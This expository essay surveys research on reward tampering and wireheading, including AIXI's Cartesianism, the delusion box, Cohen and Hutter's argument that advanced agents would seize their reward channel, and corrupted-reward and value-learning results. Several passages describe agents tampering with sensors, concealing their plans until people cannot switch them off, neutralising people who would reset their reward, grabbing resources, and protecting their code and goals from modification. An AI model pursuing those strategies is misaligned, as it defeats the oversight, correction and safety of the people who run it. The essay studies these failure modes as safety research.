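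The agent now has an accurate theory of where its reward comes from. Doing the designers' task is only one of several ways to affect the register, and it is unreliable. Writing to the register directly is more dependable. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger extends this argument to the people who press the reward button. He argues that, given enough time, AIXI will correctly conclude that its best policy is to seize the button and neutralise anyone who might stop AIXI from pressing it.

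An agent that values its inputs isn't making a mistake, by its own standards, when it falsifies them. People often call this wireheading, after rats that neglected to eat so that they could activate a wire running to the pleasure centres of their brains. Bensinger thinks the word conflates two different things. A human wirehead lacks self-control and loses sight of more complex goals in the pursuit of pleasure, whereas a reward maximiser has no other goals, and seizing the register is a very good way to achieve the one it has. He therefore suggests a term like "pleasure addiction" for the human case and "preference solipsism" for agents whose final goals concern only their own state.

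The reward-seeker's mind also stays clearer than an addict's. Ring and Orseau point out that it can change the reward number and leave its other inputs alone, so it sees the world and reasons about it as well as before. The goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace what they see and so blind themselves, which is closer to what drugs do to people. Because the reward-seeker can still see and reason, a designer can't count on tampering to make it harmless. It still needs its code to keep running, and Ring and Orseau argue that it would come to behave like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

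Bensinger distinguishes seizing one's reward from Cartesianism, since either can occur without the other. He expected Mennen's variant of AIXI, which has preferences over the environment, to have less of a problem with seizing its reward, even though it learns the same way AIXI does.

### The specialists' reply

Bensinger posted replies from three AIXI specialists without naming them. One conceded the main point about reward, that AIXI might learn that hacking its reward signal is the best way to get the maximum reward. The specialist wrote that this is fine from AIXI's point of view, at least if it doesn't soon destroy the robot. The specialist thought the important question was whether the person controlling the signal could still get AIXI to do what they wanted.

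The specialist answered that they could at first, the way adults teach children, by giving AIXI a very bad reward whenever it tried to explore something dangerous and by deceiving it where necessary. AIXI is not guaranteed to come close to the best possible behaviour in every environment, which the specialist called a blessing. It might settle on a view of the world that fits everything it sees, and never take the actions that would show the view to be wrong. It also explores no more than is strictly rational, which might make it easier to handle. The specialist guessed that a deliberately pessimistic version could be very easy to control and still very capable, though it would need some pushing to do anything. But they admitted that AIXI might be very hard to control over long periods.

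The delusion-box argument assumes, without justification, that the agent has explored enough to believe in the box. AIXI may not have, since Aslanides lists insufficient exploration among its known flaws. If its designers can keep P(DB), the probability it assigns to the box, low enough, AIXI will do its job.

This would be hard to rely on for long, because an agent can come to believe in a box without opening it. Another of the three specialists expected an AIXI with a body to build a model of itself good enough to speculate about modifying itself. Such an agent would know where its register was and what would happen if it wrote there. The two specialists' hopes therefore conflict, since one needs AIXI to stay ignorant of its own hardware and the other expects it to learn about it.

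Punishment also arrives through the channel that the agent would be taking over, so the designers can punish failed attempts but never a successful one. Suppose that honest work earns a reward of 0.9 per step, and that a failed attempt brings 100 steps of zero reward, so the agent loses 90. Success earns an extra 0.1 per step for as far ahead as the agent plans. Over 1,000 steps the gain is 100, so the agent will make the attempt if its chance of success is above 47%. Over 100,000 steps the gain is 10,000, and a chance of 0.9% is enough. If the agent expected failure to bring zero reward for the whole period, it would need a 90% chance however far ahead it planned, but Bensinger doubts that brief punishments would teach it to expect that. He adds that AIXI would notice people's hands moving towards the punishment button each time, and would correctly suspect that there would be no punishment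 without the hands.

The specialist who proposed the training also answered the charge that AIXI can't reason about changes to its own hardware. Suppose that after step 718 the robot stretches out its right arm whenever AIXI chooses the left. A program that swaps the two actions after step 718 is a computable environment, so AIXI can learn about the change, and the same goes for any computable change to its sensors. That much is right, but the specialist was thinking of AIXI as a policy chosen at the start and then followed, which takes for granted what Bensinger was objecting to. For Wyeth and Hutter, AIXI is a dualist because it believes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

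It also fails when two AIXI agents share a world. Each is part of the other's environment, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that neither agent's hypotheses then include the true environment. The specialist thought AIXI didn't need to understand itself completely, since people can't either. That seems correct for tampering, at least, because AIXI only has to predict how a memory cell affects the reward it receives, which an ordinary program can do.

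Bensinger's criticisms of AIXI's bridge therefore matter less here than AIXI's goal. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and AIXI's inventor, Hutter, write that reinforcement learning, the method of training agents by reward, does not work well for generally intelligent agents because they have an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor. They propose an agent that treats reward as evidence about what its utility function should be, with a constraint on its actions that removes the incentive to tamper.

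## Can an agent learn from reward alone what the reward reports on?

Everitt and Hutter propose that an agent should treat reward as evidence, which raises the question of what it is evidence of. Suppose the vault's owners send the agent a reward of 1 every night that the diamond stays on its stand, without telling it what the reward is for. The agent might think that reward comes when the diamond is safe, or equally that it comes when the reward register holds a 1. Both ideas predict the same reward every night as long as nobody tampers with anything, so more such nights won't help the agent choose between them.

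Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that this ambiguity would lead a sufficiently advanced agent to take control of its own reward. Ring and Orseau had assumed an agent whose utility was the number it received. In the newer argument, the agent has to learn what its reward depends on, and what it learns would lead it to take control.

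### The box and the camera

In this example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1, showing how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The box is magic so that the example can set aside the problem of measuring this. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The designers hope the agent will learn which actions raise the number, and so make the world better.

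Two models explain the agent's record of past rewards. Under the distal model, reward equals the number on the box. Under the proximal model, reward equals the number the camera sees. "Proximal" here means closer to the agent's own computation. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen pointed out that there are more models of this kind, such as one where reward equals the number travelling down the wire after the program has read it. Comparing just the two, Bayes' rule gives:

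P(distal | rewards) / P(proximal | rewards) = [P(rewards | distal) / P(rewards | proximal)] × [P(distal) / P(proximal)]

While the camera has a clear view of the box, every reward has the same probability under both models, so the first bracket on the right equals 1. The agent's odds between the models therefore stay at their prior value.

To separate the models, the agent has to make the camera see a different number from the one on the box. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent slides a sheet of paper with 0.9 written on it in front of the lens. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9 and rejects the distal model. This result was predictable from the wiring, because the reward reaches the agent only through the camera. If the designers meant the reward as a message about the world, the agent may decide that they wanted the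 message itself, and Cohen and colleagues write that "no observation can refute that".

The misled guard put the diamond at risk because it held a false belief, but here the accurate belief is the dangerous one. An agent that kept the distal model would also be wrong, since its reward depends on the camera, yet because of that mistake it would continue to work on the world. If it corrected the mistake, it would behave like the register-keeper.

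### What the argument assumes

The conclusion needs six assumptions, which Cohen went through for Hear This Idea. Each would fail for some kind of agent or setting.

| Assumption | Where it would fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would | A narrow program that does its task by habit |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty, and will pay for useful information | A pessimistic agent that avoids anything untried |
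| Its prior does not favour the distal model overwhelmingly | A chess program that knows only the board |
| Experiments cost it little | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some available course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | An agent in a sealed room, whose only output is text for a person sealed in with it |
| It would beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win | An agent hardly more capable than the people opposing it |

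Cohen supports the assumption about hypotheses with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each. To do well, it must spend the early rounds guessing what earns reward and testing its guesses. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that people can easily see how tampering would raise reward, so an advanced learning system could in principle see it too.

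The assumptions about planning, the prior and the cost of experiments work together, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that honest work earns the agent 0.6 per step, that the paper test costs it one step's reward, and that control of the camera would raise its reward to 1. If the agent gives the proximal model probability p and has N steps ahead of it, the test is worth making once

p × 0.4 × N > 0.6, which rearranges to N > 1.5/p

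With p at 1%, the agent will run the test if it has more than 150 steps left. With p at one in a million, it needs more than 1.5 million steps left, which is about 17 days at one step per second. An agent that plans only five steps ahead wouldn't run the test even if it thought the proximal model quite likely.

### Keeping hold of the reading

Once the agent has adopted the proximal model, it gets the most reward by keeping a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. It could tape a 1 over the lens today, but people would notice and switch the agent off. Cohen expects an agent that plans far ahead to do nothing that looks bad until people can no longer stop it.

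One of the podcast's hosts wondered why the agent wouldn't take the easier route of changing its own code so that the memory cell always held the maximum. Cohen replied that somebody could reset the cell or shut down the computer the next day, so the agent would still have to secure the machine. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, which Cohen and Hutter wrote for general readers, mentions asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans as threats to the camera. The agent could always use more energy to reduce these threats, some of which people need to grow food. Cutting the risk of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million is an improvement, however small, and nothing in its goal discourages using the energy.

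Cohen thought that using other AI agents as guards would not help much if they also maximise reward. The advanced agent could offer to secure everyone's reward forever, and the guards would have no reason to refuse. He also thought that giving one agent the goal of thwarting the other would be very unstable. He compared it to two people shooting basketballs from opposite sides of a court and hoping the balls collide above the hoop every time.

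An agent convinced of the distal model might also seek power to keep the number on the box high, but it would use that power to make the world good, since that is what the magic box measures. The difference between the models matters most once the agent can overpower anyone who would stop it. Until then, an agent with the proximal model has the same reason to do its job as one with the distal model, because getting caught tampering with its reward would end that reward. The ambiguity between the models explains why the agent would want control, but the catastrophe also depends on the two assumptions about power, which are much harder to judge by reasoning alone.

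### How much the prior can do

Designers have the best chance of breaking the assumption about the prior. Cohen thinks it already fails for a chess program. "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler model than one with a planet, a computer on it and a circuit that decides who has won. If a prior halves with every extra bit of description, as AIXI's does, a proximal model that is 100 bits longer gets about 10⁻³⁰ times the weight of the simpler one. By the calculation above, the agent would have to care about far more seconds than the universe has existed before the proximal model was worth testing.

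An agent that works in the world has to model computers and cameras anyway. The proximal model then requires almost nothing extra, because it only has to point to a different item in the world model the agent already has. The vault guard, for example, must understand cameras to do its job.

The podcast's other host suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen imagined the designers pressing a button to tell it. The distal model would still fit the training data unchanged, but so would the proximal model if it were amended so that reward equals what the camera sees except while somebody is pressing the button. Cohen thought that enough measures like this might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considers it, and said he would like people to investigate. But if each measure added only a few bits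 to the proximal model, the measures would mostly increase how far ahead the agent must plan before the test is worthwhile. For an agent that started out undecided between the models, twenty extra bits would lower the proximal model's probability to roughly one in a million.

Other critics deny that an advanced agent would be trying to get reward. The hosts raised Alex Turner's essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, which argues that reward shapes an agent during training without becoming the agent's goal. One host compared this to breeding from the dog in each litter that does a trick best. The later dogs might do the trick very well without knowing about treats. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, but many people don't care about having them.

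Cohen thinks evolution is a poor guide because it is slow and learns only from what actually happens. Sperm banks are too recent for it to have adapted people to them, but a training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate such cases in advance. He also thinks the dispute is partly about words. Where somebody else says a program "just wants to win at chess", he would say it is certain that reward comes from winning. He prefers his wording because it shows how strong a prior the program needs.

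Cohen's stronger reply returns to the video games. An agent that must learn its goal as it acts has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about that goal, and it can interfere with that observation. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that advanced agents would fail at certain tasks unless they tested several models of what leads to reinforcement. In another reply to critics, in *What is process-based RL?*, he regretted that the paper's first assumption only implies, and doesn't clearly state, that the agent deliberately models the origin of its reward.

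That reply works well for an agent that is still learning its goal while it acts, but less well for one whose goal settled during training. *Reward Function Design* points out that an agent that makes complex plans generally rates them with a learned value function, an internal estimate of how good a plan is, rather than the reward itself. Training makes the estimate resemble the reward, but the two differ in unfamiliar situations, and a plan to seize the camera is an unfamiliar situation. The agent might rate the plan badly even though it would bring the maximum reward, just as someone can believe that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it. Whether this would happen depends on the training, so the ambiguity argument alone isn't enough to predict it.

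### Rewards that misreport the world

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had already given a mathematical form to the gap between the reward an agent sees and the reward its designers mean. They begin with a Markov decision process, the standard model in which an agent's actions move it between states and each state pays a reward. They then add a corruption function C, so that in a state s with true reward Ṙ(s) the agent observes

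R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The corruption function turns every true reward in the shower into 1 and leaves rewards elsewhere unchanged. Another example is a real agent that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained on a boat-racing game. It circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets, and lost every race. Its sensors were fine, but the score was a bad measure of what the designers wanted. A corruption function can represent both problems.

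They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than it would have if it had known its environment from the start. They proved that if the true rewards and the corruption could be anything, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret any agent could have. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. A state with true reward x in one has true reward 1 − x in the other, and the corruption differs so that the agent sees the same rewards in both and behaves the same way. If it collects 70 units of true reward over 100 steps in one environment, it collects 30 in the other. The robot can't tell whether the shower's reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is genuine, or the reverse.

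Even if only a few states are corrupt, an agent can lose almost all the reward available to it. Everitt and colleagues next assumed that at most a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. They compared an agent that maximises observed reward with one that maximises true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. In a case with 100 states that might be corrupt, both can lose 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. Once the evidence-using agent has visited every state, its prior leads it to prefer one of them. But the same observed rewards could come from an environment where only two states are corrupt, the preferred state is truly worth 0.01, and the state that looked worst is truly worth 1.

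This result is about the worst environment, and an agent whose prior happened to suit its actual surroundings would do much better. But it does mean that a goal about true reward isn't enough when the agent can't check the readings. The evidence-using agent has the right goal but still ends up in the shower because it trusts the wrong readings.

The team also ran a small simulation on a grid of 25 tiles, one of which showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth nothing. Up to four other tiles accurately showed a reward of 0.9. Q-learning, a common algorithm that learns the value of each action in each state, settled on the false tile. After a million steps it averaged an observed reward of about 0.92 and a true reward of about 0.01, even with four accurate tiles available. A "quantilising" agent, which picks at random among all the tiles above some threshold, averaged a true reward of between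 0.67 and 0.77 with four accurate tiles, but at most 0.38 with only one. Choosing at random helps when good states outnumber false ones, but the agent still doesn't learn which are which.

### Reports from somewhere else

The robot has trouble detecting that its reward in the shower is corrupted because it can observe that reward only while standing in the shower, where the source of the corruption is always present. Everitt and colleagues therefore looked at agents that can learn about one state while in another, which they call decoupled feedback. Decoupled approval, a later training method, builds on a similar idea.

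Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent sees a reward of 0 while in the first state and 1 while in the second. Either both readings are right, or the first is wrong and both states are worth 1, or the second is wrong and both are worth 0. Now suppose the agent can see a reward for both states from each of them. If it sees 0 for the first state and 1 for the second from both, an error in either value would mean that both states were corrupt. The agent knows this is impossible, so it knows the true rewards.

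"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that an agent can learn every true reward if each state's reward can be observed either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number of states that could be corrupt. If q is 2, five observing states are enough, because at least three of them give the true reward and form a majority. An agent that uses these reports as evidence will then lose almost nothing per step, on average, in the long run. The robot could ask somebody in the kitchen what showering is worth, or its designers could bring it back to the laboratory and evaluate it carefully there. It could also learn from stories, because people can tell them anywhere and about anything.

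Watching people act is a weaker source of evidence. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers what a person values from what the person does. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent can be fooled. They note that this was debated because the agent has no interest in corrupting its evidence. In their example, the agent misperceives the person in one state, where it always sees the action that suggests a preference for that state, so it stays there for good. Cohen finds an ambiguity here similar to the one he finds in reward. The agent can suppose that people act to bring about good things, or that they act to get human-like actions recorded in its machine. He thinks the agent might find the second idea less plausible than the corresponding one about reward.

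The theorem about decoupled feedback assumes that corruption depends only on where the agent is. A short circuit in the shower meets this assumption, but a fake diamond that fools both the camera and the person in the kitchen does not, because the reports will all agree and be wrong. The model also assumes that the agent knows which state it is in and that its actions can't change the corruption. Everitt and colleagues leave relaxing these two assumptions as open questions, the second with Ring and Orseau's delusion box in mind.

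The limit on corrupt states plays much the same role as a strong prior does in Cohen's argument. The hypothesis that no reading is ever false is similar to the proximal model, since it implies that the shower is as valuable as it looks. Reports from the kitchen refute this hypothesis only because the agent is already sure that most reports are accurate statements about the states they mention. An agent that considered it possible that reward is whatever arrives at its input would see the kitchen's reports as just more input.

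### Learning a utility function from reward

In the proposal that Everitt and Hutter made in 2016, value reinforcement learning, the agent is uncertain about a true utility function u*, which scores states of the world. It takes an action, and the world ends up in a state s. Somebody who knows the true utility function, such as a chess judge, gives out an inner reward ř = u*(s). The agent receives

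r = d_s(ř)

where d_s is whatever the state's sensors do to the reward on the way. If nobody has tampered, d_s leaves it unchanged. If the agent has jammed its sensor at 1, d_s turns everything into 1.

The agent has two sets of beliefs, B and C. B contains its predictions about the world, including the probability B(r | s) that it will receive reward r in state s. C contains its probabilities for different utility functions, which imply a probability C(r | s) that the utility of s is r. When the agent receives reward r in state s, it rules out every utility function that doesn't assign r to s.

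Without a further constraint, this agent behaves exactly like one that maximises reward. Every utility function consistent with a reward of r gives the state a utility of r, so the expected utility is always r. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess player that considers two utility functions and rates the true one twice as likely as the other.

| Position | True function (probability 2/3) | False function (probability 1/3) |
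|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0 |
| The agent has lost | −1 | 1 |

The agent can lose the game on purpose and jam its sensor at 1. Only the false function assigns 1 to a lost position, so the agent expects to become certain that losing is good. It values this plan at 1 and a neutral position at 0, so it chooses to lose.

This agent's goal is about the chessboard, but its learning rule always assumes that the reward it receives is the reward the judge gave. B knows that the sensor is jammed, but C learns as if it were not. This is the misled guard's mistake, here built into the learning rule.

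Everitt and Hutter use the disagreement between B and C to detect tampering. They allow the agent an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r in every state s the action might lead to. With the jammed sensor, B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1 in the lost position, while C gives it 1/3, so the agent may not carry out that plan. Losing without tampering is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent now prefers the neutral position. Dewey's designers would have had to list every kind of tampering, but here it can be detected from the agent's own predictions.

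They prove that under this constraint the value of an action becomes

sum over s and u of B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

which contains no reward at all. The proof is short. If the agent's predictions of reward match its beliefs about utility, then its expected beliefs after the reward equal its beliefs now, so it can't plan to change its own mind in a convenient direction. It can still learn. Deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't tell you whether there is milk inside, as they put it, but seeing the milk should. Tampering is like looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

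The theorem assumes that B and C agree wherever nobody has tampered, and that at least one action passes the test. The designers can get this agreement by inferring C from the agent's reward predictions in a few states they know to be sound. In a toy experiment with ten possible utility functions and seven reward levels, two such states were enough. A reward-maximising agent in the same experiment always chose a state that fixed its reward at the maximum of 3. The constrained agent chose only from actions that passed the test, and under most settings none of those actions involved tampering.

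Everitt and Hutter also assume that sensors stay sound unless the agent deliberately interferes with them. This assumption justifies the fixed bridge. The agent has no reason to break the link between r and ř, so the link holds, and the agent is correct to learn as if r were ř. The assumption gives no protection against a thief who jams the sensor. Under a stricter reading of the constraint, an action fails if it has even a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in a state with a jammed sensor, which in a real building might rule out every action. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the condition could hold on average instead. Their result also covers only an agent that acts once and receives one reward, and they leave longer sequences for later work.

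The choice of utility functions to put in C matters as much as the constraint. Everitt and Hutter describe one that scores a state by the reward the agent would receive there, after any tampering. This function and one that scores the state itself predict the same reward in every untampered state, so reward from those states can never change the odds between them. In a tampered state, the function that scores the state itself predicts the wrong reward and is ruled out. As with Cohen's pair of models, the only test that separates the two eliminates the one we want the agent to keep. If C contained only functions that score the reward received, B would predict a reward of 1 from a jammed sensor, C would count that reward as correct, and the constraint would let the agent jam the sensor.

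Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions might start with too little weight to matter, so the outcome would again depend on the prior. They also consider admitting only utility functions that ignore the state of the sensors. To write those, the designers would have to find the part of the agent's model that describes its sensors and separate it from the part that describes the chessboard. They expect this to be hard when the model is a neural network that its makers can't interpret. Research on eliciting latent knowledge faces a similar difficulty.

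## What does each kind of agent protect?

An agent's goal and its beliefs about its own sensors together determine what it will defend. In the vault, there are four main cases.

| Agent | What it protects | What it does with its camera |
|---|---|---|
| Input-directed | The favourable reading and the hardware that carries it | Covers or bypasses it if that makes the reading more reliable |
| World-directed, accurate bridge | The diamond, and the sensors it needs to guard it | Keeps the lens clear |
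| World-directed, false fixed bridge | The reading, in the belief that this protects the diamond | Covers or bypasses it, and thinks the diamond is safe |
| Cartesian | Whatever its goal concerns, but perhaps not its own hardware | May break it without expecting to lose its sight |

The Cartesian row overlaps with the others because such an agent can have either kind of goal. A Cartesian agent differs from the others in how it models itself.

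### Why a guard looks after its camera

A world-directed agent with accurate beliefs needs no separate instruction to protect its sensors. Bensinger illustrated this with a later version of Cai, his toy agent that sees three colours. This Cai is a block of nine tiles with a sensor on its left side and a motor on its right, and it wants the world to contain as many grey tiles as possible. One of its bridge hypotheses links its perceptions to its middle-left tile. Cai can therefore work out that if this tile failed, its beliefs would be less accurate, it would choose worse actions, and there would be fewer grey tiles, so it protects the tile.

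Cai has the same reason to look after its motor and the part of its brain that holds its goals. It would refuse a pill it expected to change those goals, since a Cai with different goals would make fewer grey tiles. Its programmers don't have to list these dangers in advance. The reasoning requires Cai to believe that it is better than chance at making grey tiles, and it gives Cai no reason to value itself for its own sake. Similarly, a vault guard that stops 70% of thefts should welcome a replacement with the same goal that stops 95%, even if the owners scrap the old guard for parts.

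Suppose a thief will try to take the diamond with probability 0.3, and such a guard will stop any thief it sees and miss any it doesn't. The diamond is certain to survive if the lens is clear, but survives with probability 0.7 if a photograph covers the lens. A clear lens is therefore worth 0.3 of the diamond's value to the guard, which would accept any risk of losing the diamond below 0.3 to keep the lens clear. This is an upper limit, because a guard that could stop only two thirds of the thieves it saw would gain 0.2.

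The register-keeper is content with the photograph, so it gains nothing from the clear lens. It only wants the register to read 1, and if the tape holds, the register will read 1 whether or not a thief comes. The misled guard also assigns the clear lens a value of zero, because it thinks that a 1 guarantees a diamond.

### The anvil

Cai protects its sensor because it can imagine what would happen without it. Yudkowsky argued that AIXI can't do this. The entry *Anvil Problem* quotes his prediction that AIXI and AIXItl "will at some point drop an anvil on their own heads" to see what happens. He reasoned that neither can conceive of an outside event changing its own computations.

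In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger considers what such an agent might expect after the anvil lands. If it has spent its whole life in a laboratory, it will probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If it has noticed that its lens sometimes gets gritty, it might smash the camera, expecting to see better without the lens. It might also expect to lift heavier objects once its clumsy body is gone. An agent could make these mistakes without valuing percepts. A Cartesian guard that cared only about the diamond might wedge the vault door shut with its own processor and expect to keep guarding.

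Hutter has always maintained that AIXI would not drop the anvil, because people believed for centuries in a soul separate from the body and mostly got along fine. But people also feel pain, which warns them off many kinds of damage whatever they believe about souls. Designers could try to imitate pain by lowering AIXI's reward whenever it starts to lift the anvil. Bensinger objects that this would teach AIXI to predict what its programmers think is deadly. If they wouldn't notice an unusual danger, AIXI would expect no punishment for approaching it. It might also jump off a cliff to check whether there was a large reward at the bottom.

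AIXI does have something like a concept of death, though. Its hypotheses include environments that may stop sending percepts, so the probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, so if the probabilities add up to 0.9, the agent estimates a 10% chance of dying at that step. They prove that the agent will act exactly as if death were a state with a reward of 0 forever.

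Whether the agent protects its life then depends on the numbers its designers choose for its rewards. Suppose it expects a reward of 0.6 per step for the next 100 steps. Living is worth 60 and dying is worth 0, so it avoids death. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −40 and dying is still worth 0, so it prefers death. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment and receives only negative rewards will take an action that is certain to kill it, if one is available. They suggest that designers could use this as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became able to, but they admit that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

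AIXI doesn't know its environment, and experience misleads it about death. Suppose a faulty cable gives the guard a 10% chance of destruction every night, and the guard starts with even odds that the cable is this dangerous or harmless. Each night it survives multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9, so after 50 nights they are about 1 to 200, though the cable is as dangerous as it was at the start. Only the guard's own destruction would be decisive evidence of the danger, and it can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero along the course of action it actually takes.

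AIXI may still believe that an untried action, such as stepping off a cliff, would kill it. Bensinger doubts that it would give such beliefs much weight, because AIXI gives longer programs less weight, and a program that matches another's percepts and then stops needs an extra rule for stopping. So AIXI can represent its own death but would have trouble learning what would cause it. An agent that counted itself as one guard among many could check how many others with the same cable had burned out.

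### When the environment can rewrite the agent

The agents that used Ring and Orseau's delusion box took no risk, because nothing could destroy them. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent's code inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it. An infinitely fast device outside the environment runs whatever code it finds there. Each of the agent's actions now also includes a new version of its code.

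They also introduce a survival agent, which gets utility 1 at each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argue in Statement 5 that this agent will stop exploring in some environments. In their example, the agent can take action 1, which is safe, or action 0, which makes the environment delete the agent's code for one step and then restore it. Once the agent is sure enough that its environment works this way, it never tries action 0 again. If the environment later changed so that action 0 became harmless, or even useful for survival, the agent would never find out.

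Statement 6 gives special conditions under which the optimal reward-seeker with a delusion box behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent. "Optimal" means that the agent already knows its true environment. The agent's code can only be the original program or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action, never changes its own code and makes the box report 0. The agent's observations must also have room for everything the environment sends, including the true reward, alongside the number that the box reports. This lets the agent falsify its reward and still see what is going on.

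While the original code is running, the agent has the box report a reward of 1. If the simpleton replaces that code, the reward falls to 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is in place, which is also how the survival agent's utility is defined. Both agents look equally far ahead, so they rank every action alike. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect the same of a reward-seeker that must learn about its environment, but they don't prove it.

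This argument depends heavily on the replacement being the simpleton. If the replacement were instead a program that did nothing except keep the box reporting 1, the reward-seeker would lose no reward by being replaced, but the survival agent would still lose everything it values. The reward-seeker protects the reading, and it protects its code only if it expects the reading to fall without that code. In the vault, it would have a reason to guard the diamond only if losing the diamond made the owners more likely to rewrite its code or disable the box.

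The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker face a harder choice, because the box blinds them to threats while they use it. Ring and Orseau expect the goal-seeker either to pursue its goal honestly or to make itself safe first, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The prediction-seeker has the same problem for longer, because looking out for danger means making prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker also needs to survive, but it could keep its code intact for ever and learn nothing, so it still has a reason to look at the world.

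### Would the agent just sit there?

Some people think that an agent with control of its own reward would be harmless because it would have nothing left to do. The forum post *Artificial intelligence wireheading* suggests that an advanced AI would "brick" itself by working out how to wirehead, then ignore commands and lose interest in everything else. The poster thought safeguards would only delay this, since they would get weaker as the AI got smarter, but suspected that somebody had already considered and rejected the idea.

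Whether the argument works depends on how far ahead the agent plans and how secure its control is. Suppose reward can't go above 1 per step, and the agent has set its register to 1. At each step, there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody will permanently reset the register. An agent that plans ten steps ahead expects to lose less than a ten-thousandth of one step's reward to this risk. If it would have to give up more reward than that to reduce the risk, it will do nothing.

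An agent that plans a million steps ahead expects to collect only about 632,000 steps' worth of reward out of a possible million. Halving the risk would raise this to about 787,000, so the agent would give up as much as 150,000 steps' worth of reward to halve it. The people who might reset the register are part of the risk, so the agent has a strong reason to deal with them. As Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Conversation, it could always use more energy to reduce the remaining threats.

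The limit on reward also matters, because an agent whose register could hold any number would want more memory to store a larger one. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for an AI turning most resources into infrastructure for its goal at people's expense. A cap removes the reason to store ever larger numbers, but the agent still has reason to make the current number safer. The same is true with homeostatic rewards, which are highest when some quantity stays near a set level and which researchers tested on trained agents in 2026. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's general worry that an AI with harmless goals could still do a lot of harm pursuing them.

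The objection does hold for some agents. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that works in episodes and cares only about its reward in the current one. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in its observations and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, with a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. By the time the agent could affect anything outside, it has already received all the reward it cares about, so power over the outside world is useless to it. But it could still gain from influencing the operator while the door is shut.

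Even this design relies on the agent's beliefs. An agent that wrongly believed outside events could change its reward for the current episode would have a reason to seek power outside. The argument for its safety therefore depends on its world model becoming accurate with experience, so that it eventually learns that outside power is useless. But an agent indifferent to the outside world would fail as a guard, because it would have no reason to stop a theft there.

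### What a covered camera proves

If the owners find a photograph taped over the lens, they can't conclude that the guard cares only about its input. A misled guard would do the same out of concern for the diamond, and a Cartesian guard might block or break its camera because it expected to see better.

An accurate guard that cares about the diamond might also have a good reason to cover the lens. Suppose thieves have tapped the camera's feed to time their visits, and the diamond has a 40% chance of going missing if the lens is clear but 30% if it is covered. The guard should then cover the lens. Ring and Orseau make a similar point about the delusion box. They expect the survival agent to avoid the box because the agent needs accurate information about threats to its code. But some environments might rewrite any agent that doesn't use the box, and there the survival agent would use it.

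Part of an agent may also tamper even if the agent as a whole has a goal about the world. *Superintelligence and wireheading* discusses an agent made of several modules, one of which gives ratings. Another module whose goal was high ratings might protect the rating module only to keep receiving them. The post concludes that wireheading might be a problem even for agents that seem immune to it. One commenter doubted this, asking why designers would train the decision-making module to improve the ratings of future decisions rather than the current one.

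A clear lens doesn't prove that the guard cares about the diamond either. A register-keeper that has already written a 1 into its register no longer needs the camera to get that reading, but it may want the camera to watch for owners coming to reset the register. In the earlier calculation, the photograph made the camera worthless to the register-keeper only because there was no threat of a reset.

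The owners could learn more by securing the feed and telling the guard they had done so. An accurate guard that cared about the diamond would then take the photograph down. A misled guard would leave it up, because it thinks the photograph keeps the diamond safe. A register-keeper would also prefer to leave it up, but would take it down if it expected the owners to check and switch the guard off.

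## Can a goal be defined over the agent's model of the world?

In the vault examples, the informed guard is simply assumed to care about the diamond. To build that guard, a designer would have to write its goal as a formula that the agent could compute using only its own data. In Hibbard's proposal, the agent first infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, then computes utility from the states of that model.

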